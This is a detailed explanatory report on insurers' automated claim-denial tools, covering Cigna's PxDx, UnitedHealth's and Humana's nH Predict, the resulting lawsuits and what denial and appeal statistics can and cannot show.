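In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can detect nerve damage from diabetes. In a presentation that year, the company estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. The estimated savings were roughly $135 per denial, so reviewing each claim in the ordinary way would have cost more than it saved.

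Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with a Cigna-managed plan, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test in the fall of 2021 confirmed it. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it was necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had cited his records and still reached the wrong answer, so a doctor's review of the file does not guarantee a correct decision.

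### More than 300,000 denials in two months

Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents that ProPublica examined. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

ProPublica's 2023 article attributes the 1.2-second average to the documents but does not show the calculation. A 2024 ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes spreadsheets from January and February 2022 that counted each medical director's cases and gave each type of task a "handle time," which was four minutes for prior authorization. Cigna said the handle time was the average its doctors took to reach a decision, while former staff said it was the maximum they were supposed to spend. If the 1.2 seconds came from a figure like this, it might be a company standard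 rather than a measurement of how long doctors took.

The number of denials per doctor is more informative because it limits how long each denial could have taken on average, whatever the true figure was. The spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx denials under one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, in those two months. If she had worked 40 hours a week and done nothing else, she would have had about 10 seconds for each. Two other doctors had more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. If the former doctors are right, these three doctors could not have read the patients' medical records.

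At four minutes per claim, the time listed for prior authorization, reviewing 300,000 claims individually would have kept about 60 doctors busy full-time for two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors and would add to the cost of medicine.

A former Cigna executive who helped conceive PxDx said that colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone," but that the company's lawyers approved it. A US House committee later asked Cigna for its legal memos on PxDx, as ProPublica reported in a follow-up article, and two organizations that accredit health insurers opened investigations. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

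### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said in a July press release that PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services that it covers only for certain diagnoses, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. According to Cigna, the software pays 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all the company's claims.

These percentages are consistent with ProPublica's count. If 6% of the claims were denied, 300,000 denials would mean that PxDx checked about 5 million claims in two months. A small percentage can still affect many people, and the approval rate does not show how many of the denials were correct.

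Cigna also says that PxDx never denies anyone care, because the check happens after treatment. The patient has already had the test by then, but may still get a bill, as van Terheyden did. Cigna says most patients pay nothing extra, because an in-network provider should not bill them after a PxDx denial. This gives less protection to PPO members who go out of network. According to the 2014 presentation, adding the nerve test could raise patients' out-of-pocket costs.

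Cigna compares PxDx with Medicare's practice of refusing claims that lack an accepted diagnosis code. ProPublica disputes the comparison, reporting that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not deny claims on medical grounds. Even if Cigna is right about Medicare, the comparison would not settle whether Cigna kept its promises to members of private plans.

A stronger argument for PxDx is that doctors can exercise medical judgment when they write the coverage policy. If the evidence shows that a test helps only patients with certain conditions, a doctor may add little by reconsidering that question for each claim. This argument is plausible for chemical peels, but weaker when the right decision depends on facts that the codes leave out, as it does for a patient with chest pain.

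Cigna offers to pay a denied claim automatically if the provider resubmits it with an accepted diagnosis code. This is useful when the first code was a mistake, but it also means that the outcome depends on the code both times.

### Who could sue over PxDx

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's first article. By 2024 there were six named plaintiffs, who hoped to represent everyone with a PxDx denial. They claimed unpaid benefits under ERISA. They also alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty by violating the plans' terms, and that it had violated California's Unfair Competition Law by breaking a state rule on who may deny care.

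Cigna asked Judge Dale Drozd to dismiss the whole case. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) produced these results:

| Plaintiff | What Cigna refused to pay for | Benefits claim | Fiduciary claim | California claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kisting-Leung | Two ultrasounds | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
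| Thornhill | Gene expression profiling | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Bredlow | IVF treatment | Dismissed | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Rentsch | Four epidural injections | Dismissed | Survived | Dismissed |
| Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |
| Abbas | Monitoring linked to surgery, and an epidural | Dismissed | Survived | Survived |

The first three plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, failed on the second and third claims because they lacked standing, which requires an injury caused by the disputed conduct. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and that these three had no such letters. Their lawyers argued that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge accepted Kessel's account, which meant that none of the three had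 a PxDx denial.

All six had standing to sue for benefits, since Cigna had refused to pay each of them. They lost that claim because they did not identify the plan terms that entitled them to coverage. Kisting-Leung quoted a Cigna medical policy that seemed to support her ultrasounds, but the judge treated it as a guideline for deciding claims and not as part of the plan. A member planning a similar suit would need to quote the plan document itself.

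Randall Rentsch's last denial was in February 2018, so his benefits and California claims were too late. The judge would not extend those deadlines because one of his denial letters had mentioned PxDx. His fiduciary claim survived under a separate federal time limit that depends on what a plaintiff actually knew. Rentsch said he learned of the practice only from ProPublica, and the letter did not prove he knew earlier.

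### Why "by a Medical Director" mattered

The plaintiffs based their fiduciary claim on a term in their plans under which medical necessity decisions are made "by a Medical Director." Unlike UMR, Cigna did not dispute that it was a fiduciary, but it denied breaking the term. In its motion, Cigna (2024) argued that the plans set no particular method of review and stated that procedures would vary with the type of service. Its medical directors used PxDx, so in its view a medical director made each decision.

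Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of an ambiguous term if the plan gives the administrator authority to interpret it. Drozd assumed that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard and still rejected its reading. He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

He took the same view of the California rule, under which only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. According to the plaintiffs, the algorithm made the denials, and doctors could not even supervise it in the 1.2 seconds they spent on each one.

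Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the California rule. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd decided that the rule regulates insurance because it means Californians can no longer give up review by a professional in exchange for a lower premium. His order does not address whether the plaintiffs' plans were self-insured and so exempt from most state insurance law. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) described the remaining plaintiffs' plans as sponsored by their employers and administered by Cigna, which could describe self-insured plans.

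The fiduciary ruling has limits too, since it depends on a promise in these particular plans. Cigna argued that ERISA's own requirement of a "full and fair review" applies only after a denial, when the member appeals. Drozd did not need to decide this, because breaking a plan term was enough. A self-insured plan without that promise could still argue that it was free to let software make the first decision. Insurers could also remove the promise from future plans.

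The judge also did not set a minimum review time or require doctors to read the medical record. For an emergency claim, though, a doctor's involvement alone would not be enough. Suppose a medical director spends five minutes on the chest-pain patient's claim but sees only the reflux code and the plan's policy. That might count as a decision by a medical director, but it would fall short of the review of symptoms that the federal departments expect before a first denial.

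Drozd also allowed the plaintiffs to seek an injunction changing how Cigna handles claims, relying partly on *Hill v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan*, a 2005 appeals court decision about emergency claims. In *Hill*, the court reasoned that paying one member's wrongly refused claim would leave the insurer's method in place for everyone else. An injunction would not by itself pay old bills.

### Which facts are still in dispute?

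At this stage a judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Drozd's ruling therefore does not establish that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that PxDx made the decisions. He sided with Cigna on the one factual question he settled with evidence, which was whether PxDx had processed the first three plaintiffs' claims.

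In its 2025 answer, Cigna admits that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm." Software that follows fixed steps to compare codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a simple one. The label should matter less to the case than what the doctors did.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs described superficial rubber-stamping, while Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial.

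Even Cigna's version does not mention the medical record. If the policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses, a doctor who sees an unlisted code and little else has almost nothing to decide. Evidence that medical directors sometimes rejected the software's proposed denials would help Cigna. If they almost never did, that would support the plaintiffs, although Cigna could reply that the proposed denials were correct.

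### The class actions in California and Connecticut

The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, so the case went ahead on the surviving claims. In August 2026, the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed only Abbas and left the claims of Samantha Dababneh, Rentsch and the proposed class in place. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows an "order of dismissal" the next day, but this did not end the case. Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff with a surviving California claim.

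A second proposed class action is under way in Connecticut. The suit dates from November 2, 2023, and Cigna asked the court to dismiss it in March 2024, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Amy Snyder and the other plaintiffs also allege that PxDx violated ERISA and state unfair competition law. The two cases share much of their evidence, and Cigna's witnesses testify only once for both.

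By late August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs' next major step is to ask for class certification, which would let Dababneh and Rentsch represent other members. Without it, the case would cover only their own claims, for one vitamin D test and four epidural injections. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna applied the same practice to everyone. Cigna responds that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim, that some members never appealed, and that many in-network patients never owed anything.

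The two sides proposed October 29, 2026, as the deadline for the plaintiffs' brief on certification. Georgetown Law's list of filings ends in August, so it does not show whether the plaintiffs met that deadline. Under the same proposal, Cigna's response would be due January 11, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply March 15. An earlier scheduling order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

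## What happens when an insurer uses a prediction to manage coverage?

The main public evidence about an insurer's use of a predictive model comes from nursing-home care under Medicare Advantage, not from emergency claims under PPO plans. A Medicare Advantage insurer can stop paying while the patient is still in the nursing home, so a denial can end the care, but an emergency patient has usually already been treated and faces a bill.

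UMR's alleged lists and Cigna's PxDx apply fixed rules to codes. nH Predict, the model in the nursing-home cases, instead produces an estimate, and the parties disagree about how much it influenced the people who made the decisions. The same dispute could arise if a PPO plan used a model to score emergency claims for likely overpayment and sent the high-scoring ones to a doctor.

### What nH Predict estimates

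Skilled nursing facilities treat patients who are well enough to leave the hospital but still need daily nursing or rehabilitation. The company naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020. These dates come from UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a February court filing that gives the company's fullest account of the tool.

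nH Predict compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), which summarizes the allegations in a suit against Humana, another insurer. The comparison draws on a database of about six million patients, writes Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a critic of the insurance industry. UnitedHealth adds that the data cover only stays in skilled nursing facilities, not in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

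The tool's best-known result is an estimated length of stay. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy they will need, how likely they are to return to the hospital, and what help they will need after leaving. It reports where similar patients went next. For an 84-year-old with a broken hip who lives alone, for example, it might estimate that the patient will stay 20 days and need help with bathing at home.

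UnitedHealth says this information goes to the nursing facility, naviHealth's staff, patients, families and other caregivers. The plaintiffs in the Humana case allege that Humana's employees refused to give patients their nH Predict reports. A patient who cannot see the report cannot correct mistakes in it. If the report listed the 84-year-old as living with a spouse who had died, the estimate could be too short and the family might never find out why.

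### Predicting a stay is different from judging need

Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other requirements, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. That test is about the patient's current condition, whereas a predicted length of stay estimates how long the patient will remain based on what happened to other people.

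How long past patients stayed is an imperfect guide to how long they needed care. Some may have left early because their insurer stopped paying or a relative could care for them, and others may have stayed longer because they had no one to care for them at home.

A prediction that is right on average can still be badly wrong for one person. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 12, 14, 20 and 44 days of care. The average is 20 days, so a model that predicted 20 for each patient would have no average error. But a plan that stopped paying after day 20 would not cover the last 24 days of care for the fifth patient, who is probably the sickest.

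The same difference would matter for an emergency claim. In the study of Anthem's policy by Chou and colleagues, 26.5% of visits for chest pain ended in admission or transfer. A model that predicted every such patient would go home would be right almost three-quarters of the time, but it would not help decide whether a particular patient met the prudent layperson standard.

### Two accounts of how naviHealth used it

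Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide how much care to cover, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended. The plaintiffs also allege that employees had to follow nH Predict's results or risk losing their jobs, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. That figure does not by itself give the error rate for all denials.

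Potter writes that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. He cites the news outlet STAT's reporting on internal company documents.

For a single patient with a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours, so the target makes more sense as an average over many patients. It could still affect individuals. Suppose a care coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 400 days in total. The target allows four extra days. If one patient needs 10 extra days, the coordinator misses the target unless the other 19 leave a combined six days early.

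An insurer could track the gap between predicted and actual stays just to check the model's accuracy, which would be harmless. But if the company judges staff on the gap, they have a reason to make stays match the predictions. Shortening stays to match would make the model look more accurate, and if naviHealth later trained it on those stays, its new predictions would be shorter too.

UnitedHealth's February 2026 filing describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them physicians. The director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides under Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict."

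UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge and to help set the dates of coverage reviews, and that they can choose different dates if their clinical judgment calls for it. The company also says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. This wording suggests that they used it for some part of prior authorization earlier, when some of the disputed denials took place.

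UnitedHealth has described its position in different ways. In a 2023 statement reprinted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the company called the tool a guide and denied using it to make coverage determinations. In a 2025 ruling, Judge John Tunheim cited a 2024 brief and wrote that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict." He may have meant use in coverage decisions, since the 2026 filing describes the tool's role in scheduling.

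### How a prediction could lead to denials that doctors sign

Both accounts could be partly true. Doctors may make every denial without seeing the prediction, while the prediction still affects which cases they review and when. The following mechanisms are inferences from the process UnitedHealth describes, and no court has found that any of them caused a denial.

A prediction affects coverage most directly through the scheduling of reviews. At each review, the coordinator either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director, so coverage can end at any review. Suppose a patient needs six weeks of care, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. The chance of a wrongful denial is about 10% with two reviews and about 26% with six. If a short predicted length of care leads a coordinator to schedule more reviews, it raises this risk even if every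 doctor applies the same standard.

Some reviews are necessary, because patients recover and Medicare does not cover nursing-home care they no longer need. UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires facilities to assess patients on a schedule, with the first assessment no later than the eighth day. This requirement supports periodic reviews in general, but it does not show that the predicted discharge date is a good way for an insurer to time them.

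A prediction can also change what a coordinator thinks needs explaining. If a patient is predicted to stay 20 days, continued care looks normal on day 15 but looks like an exception on day 25, even if the test results are the same. A coordinator who was unsure on both days might approve care on day 15 and refer the case to the medical director on day 25. The director would then review the case independently, but only because the patient had stayed longer than predicted.

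Some patients may leave early even though the insurer hasn't denied coverage. If the facility and family have planned for a discharge on day 20, they may go ahead with it even though the patient would benefit from another week. The insurer's denial statistics would not include these cases. But planning ahead also has benefits. UnitedHealth says it gives coordinators time to arrange home care and order safety equipment, which could let a patient go home safely instead of waiting in a facility.

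Case records could help distinguish between these possibilities. If referrals to medical directors jumped just after the predicted date among patients with similar medical needs, the prediction probably influenced the process. If referrals did not jump, and the directors often approved the cases they received, UnitedHealth's account would be more convincing. A stronger test would hide the prediction from some randomly chosen coordinators and compare their patients' coverage and health with those of other coordinators' patients.

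The before-and-after evidence is less precise. *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth took over the reviews at about the same time as UnitedHealthcare began using the tool, so naviHealth's staff or policies could have raised the denial rate without the model.

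### Why the contract claims survived

UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to dismiss the case on two grounds. One was that the plaintiffs had not finished Medicare's appeals process, which has four levels, starting with an independent reviewer and ending at the Medicare Appeals Council. People normally have to complete the process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had.

Tunheim agreed that the requirement applied but waived it. Patients who lost coverage had to pay for care themselves or go without it, and some allegedly got worse or died. A later payment could not undo that harm. The plaintiffs also alleged that UnitedHealth made the appeals process impossible to finish by issuing new denials after patients won and by paying claims when appeals neared the last level, which ended the case. UnitedHealth denies these allegations, but at that stage the judge had to assume they were true.

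UnitedHealth also argued that federal law displaced the plaintiffs' seven claims, which all relied on state law. The Medicare Act overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, apart from rules on licensing and solvency. Tunheim dismissed five of the claims, including unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices, because they would have regulated matters that federal standards already cover.

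The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. To determine whether the company kept that promise, the court would need to read the documents and find out who made the decisions, but not decide how much care Medicare should have covered. Federal rules restrict how Medicare Advantage plans use algorithms, but the surviving claims do not depend on those rules.

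The reasoning resembles that in the ruling against Cigna, which depended on a promise of decisions "by a Medical Director." UnitedHealth's promise is looser because clinical services staff could include people who are not doctors.

In June 2025, Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider and confirmed that the case could continue only over breaches of the plan documents' terms. The plaintiffs could prove that software made the decisions and win their contract claims without the court determining whether a particular patient needed another week in a nursing home.

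### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

UnitedHealth next tried to limit the first stage of evidence exchange to the eight named plaintiffs and whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in their cases. The two sides would exchange evidence about the rest of the proposed class only if those plaintiffs survived a request for judgment without a trial. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because the two sides would have to repeat much of the work if UnitedHealth lost the first stage, and because evidence about the named plaintiffs overlapped with evidence about everyone else.

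The refusal matters in a case about a prediction because eight files might show that a doctor signed each denial, but only a much larger set could show whether denials clustered around the dates the model predicted.

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, or nearly 55,000 pages, and the two sides were arguing over the rest. Elkins's March order divided the requests as follows:

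| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage reviews | Policies and staff training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals |
| nH Predict | Documents on its design, goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
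| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay, and related documents on buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue, profit and company value |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI board, and government investigations of AI in these decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

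Elkins included documents from before July 2019 because a change in training, incentives or denials after nH Predict arrived could be indirect evidence that the tool influenced decisions. She left out rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because UnitedHealth had given evidence that it did not use the tool there, and the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to the contrary. She did not decide whether the company used the tool to determine coverage in nursing facilities.

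She withheld the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to a contract claim. That is reasonable for the question Tunheim left open, because performance reviews and instructions to staff are better evidence than code of whether employees felt bound by a prediction. But without the data and rules, the plaintiffs' experts cannot rerun the model or check how often its estimates were wrong for particular kinds of patient. The case could therefore establish who made the decisions without providing much new information about the model's accuracy.

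### The dispute over class certification and damages

The plaintiffs want to represent Medicare Advantage members whose benefits UnitedHealth has denied since November 2019 because of nH Predict. Those members should be fairly easy to identify if the model made the decisions, as the plaintiffs allege. But if it only influenced the timing of reviews, someone would have to work out which denials would not have happened without it. UnitedHealth argues in its latest response, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), that a class would not be appropriate.

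Damages are also hard to calculate for a class. To decide what care each member should have received, a court would have to return to Medicare's rules on medical need. One of the plaintiffs' theories avoids this by basing damages on the price of the insurance. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for a review by clinical staff, did not get it, and so overpaid for their plans. They have asked for the bids UnitedHealth submitted to Medicare, which contain the figures behind each plan's premium.

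UnitedHealth Group responded in August 2026 by asking to add a new defense, the filed-rate doctrine, in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). Under this doctrine, courts generally refuse to award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about their pricing theory for years and had missed the deadline by more than a year. Elkins allowed the defense on September 1, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but did not rule on whether it was correct. If the defense succeeds, it could remove the plaintiffs' simplest way of measuring losses across the class.

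The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request class certification and called for the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because when Elkins later allowed the new defense, she gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

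### How the Humana case differs

Humana's Medicare Advantage members brought a similar suit in Kentucky over the same tool, nH Predict. They allege that Humana promised an individual assessment, used the tool instead, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from its results. In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings let part of the case go ahead.

Jennings reasoned differently from Tunheim about appeals. Tunheim found that every claim against UnitedHealth was tied to a denial of benefits, but he excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process. Jennings found that the contract and good-faith claims against Humana were not tied to benefit decisions, because members could prove that Humana broke its promise without showing that it owed them more care.

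More of the case against Humana survived than of the case against UnitedHealth. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the fraud and unjust enrichment claims could proceed along with the contract and good-faith claims. Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth, so the two courts disagree about how much state law the Medicare Act displaces.

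The contract claims against Humana also cover everyone who bought one of its Medicare Advantage plans, including people who never filed a claim. Members would have to show only that they paid for a kind of review that Humana did not provide, not that nH Predict caused a particular denial. The case was still in pretrial in July 2026, when the court issued another scheduling order, according to Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc*.

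## How accurate are automated coverage decisions?

The nH Predict lawsuits may establish who made the decisions without showing how many were correct, since that requires knowing what the plan should have decided in each case.

### What counts as a wrong decision?

A wrongful denial is a refusal to pay for something the plan had to cover. Refusing the chest-pain patient's emergency room claim is an example if the symptoms met the prudent layperson standard, whatever the final diagnosis. A wrongful approval is a payment the plan could properly have refused. Under most of the insurers' policies described earlier, this includes paying for an ambulance when the patient could safely have gone by car.

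The plan's terms and the law determine whether a coverage decision is correct, but someone has to apply them to the facts. Researchers can ask independent experts to read the file, although experts sometimes disagree. They can also use appeal results, but these cover only decisions that somebody challenged, and in an internal appeal the plan reviews its own decision.

Some developers instead measure how well a model predicts what insurers did. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that is right about 80% of the time when it predicts a denial. The tool gave one claim a 79.8% chance of denial, partly because processing had taken 55 days, the amount was high ($8,909) and the claim dated from June. None of these facts shows whether the patient needed the care. A hospital could use such forecasts to prepare for denials, but even a perfect score would mean only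 that the model correctly predicted the insurers' decisions, including the mistaken ones.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead when most claims are valid. Suppose a plan receives 1,000 emergency claims and should pay 950 of them. A program that is right 90% of the time on both valid and invalid claims would wrongly deny 95 and rightly deny 45, so 68% of its denials would be wrong. A program that paid every claim would be more accurate overall, at 95%.

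### Is nH Predict wrong 90% of the time?

The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), which began the case against UnitedHealth, alleges that the company knew nH Predict "has a 90% error rate." The number seems to come from a later paragraph, which alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either in internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. The plaintiffs made that allegation "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but do not know first-hand.

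Even if the allegation is true, it covers only the denials that people appealed. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 of those would be reversed. If every appeal was decided correctly, 180 denials would be wrong and 20 would be right. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

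The 0.2% figure fits this case poorly. The plaintiffs took it from KFF's 2021 data on marketplace plans, which are individual policies sold under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage plans. Medicare Advantage members appeal much more often, at least when an insurer refuses prior authorization.

Appeals can also reach the wrong result. Gene Lokken's family appealed when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing-home care. The insurer rejected the appeal, writing that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. The plaintiffs say that his physical therapist's notes recorded weakness and limited movement, and that the insurer had not reviewed them when it ended his coverage. Because the appeal failed, a count based on appeals would classify the decision to end the lead plaintiff's coverage as correct.

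### Why appeals are a poor guide to other denials

Appealing takes time and effort, so people are more likely to do it when they have a large bill, good records or a doctor willing to help. Many people who appeal probably also have stronger cases. Suppose 100 of a plan's 1,000 denials are wrong. If 20 of those 100 patients appeal and win, while 5 of the other 900 appeal and lose, the overturn rate is 80% even though the error rate is 10%.

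An overturn rate can also understate the error rate. A very sick patient with an excellent case may be unable to appeal, while someone with a weak case and a $90,000 bill has good reason to try. No standard correction converts an overturn rate into an error rate.

Overturn rates also depend on the service, so the average across all services can differ from the rate for any one of them. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) notes that more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, were overturned in California's state-regulated commercial plans. Gartner used records of independent reviews in New York and California to train models to predict appeal outcomes. The models could also classify a description as insufficient, because a statement such as "My hospital stay was denied" could describe either a proper or an improper denial.

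A reversal may also reflect new evidence. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. In that case, the first decision could have been reasonable given the documents the insurer had, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along.

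The federal departments expect a PPO plan to consider the relevant documents before it denies an emergency claim. So if a patient with chest pain wins an appeal by sending in the triage nurse's notes, the plan cannot easily excuse its first decision by saying it had not seen them.

### Denial and appeal rates

The most detailed public data on private insurance come from plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) also collects the few published figures that include employer plans. Medicare Advantage figures mostly concern prior authorization, which insurers decide before care, so they provide little information about emergency visits.

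| Coverage | Share denied | Share of denials appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov plans, claims after care, 2024 | 19% in network, 37% out of network | Under 1% (in network) | About 34% |
| Individual and group insurance nationally, 2024 | 16% | Not published | Not published |
| Connecticut's largest insurers, including group plans, 2024 | 14% | Not in KFF's summary | Not in KFF's summary |
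| Vermont insurers, including group plans, 2024 | 8.5% | Not in KFF's summary | Not in KFF's summary |
| Self-insured private employer plans | No comparable public data | No comparable public data | No comparable public data |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

Members appealed at least 262,982 of the roughly 85 million in-network denials in the marketplace data, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, but its counts work out to 63%. The data leave out small numbers, which may explain the difference. Members took at least 5,881 cases to external review, but the published data are not enough to calculate how often they won.

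Insurers do not report which services they refused, so nobody can calculate a denial rate for emergency room or ambulance claims from their reports. The reasons they give are also vague. "Other" makes up 36% of the reasons for in-network denials, administrative problems 25%, and medical necessity 5%. That 5% could leave out many disputes over emergencies. For example, UMR allegedly denied claims by telling members that the plan excluded the treatment, and exclusions are a separate category that makes up 13% of the reasons.

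The marketplace figures also omit plans sold on state-run marketplaces and 52 insurers that have since left the federal marketplace or whose states have left it. They can overstate denials because, if a hospital corrects a mistake by filing a new claim instead of resubmitting the old one, the original still counts as denied even after the plan pays. The 37% denial rate for out-of-network claims includes non-emergency care that many plans never agreed to cover, so it is not an estimate of how often PPO members' emergency claims are denied.

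The Affordable Care Act requires similar reporting for employer coverage, but the federal government has so far applied the requirement only to marketplace plans, according to KFF. State reporting laws do not cover self-insured private employers, so the most common kind of job-based coverage has no published denial rate. The national 16% figure comes from the state insurance commissioners' association, which shares its full data only with regulators.

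Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million. According to KFF, insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed, with rates ranging from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The data do not show the type of service or plan.

Comparing insurers by denial rate can mislead as well. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member while UnitedHealth received one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for more routine services can have a low denial rate without denying fewer requests.

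The figures closest to the nH Predict dispute concern admission to skilled nursing facilities. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) raised concerns about the initial denials in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that 19 companies denied 12% of requests in June 2024, with a range from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

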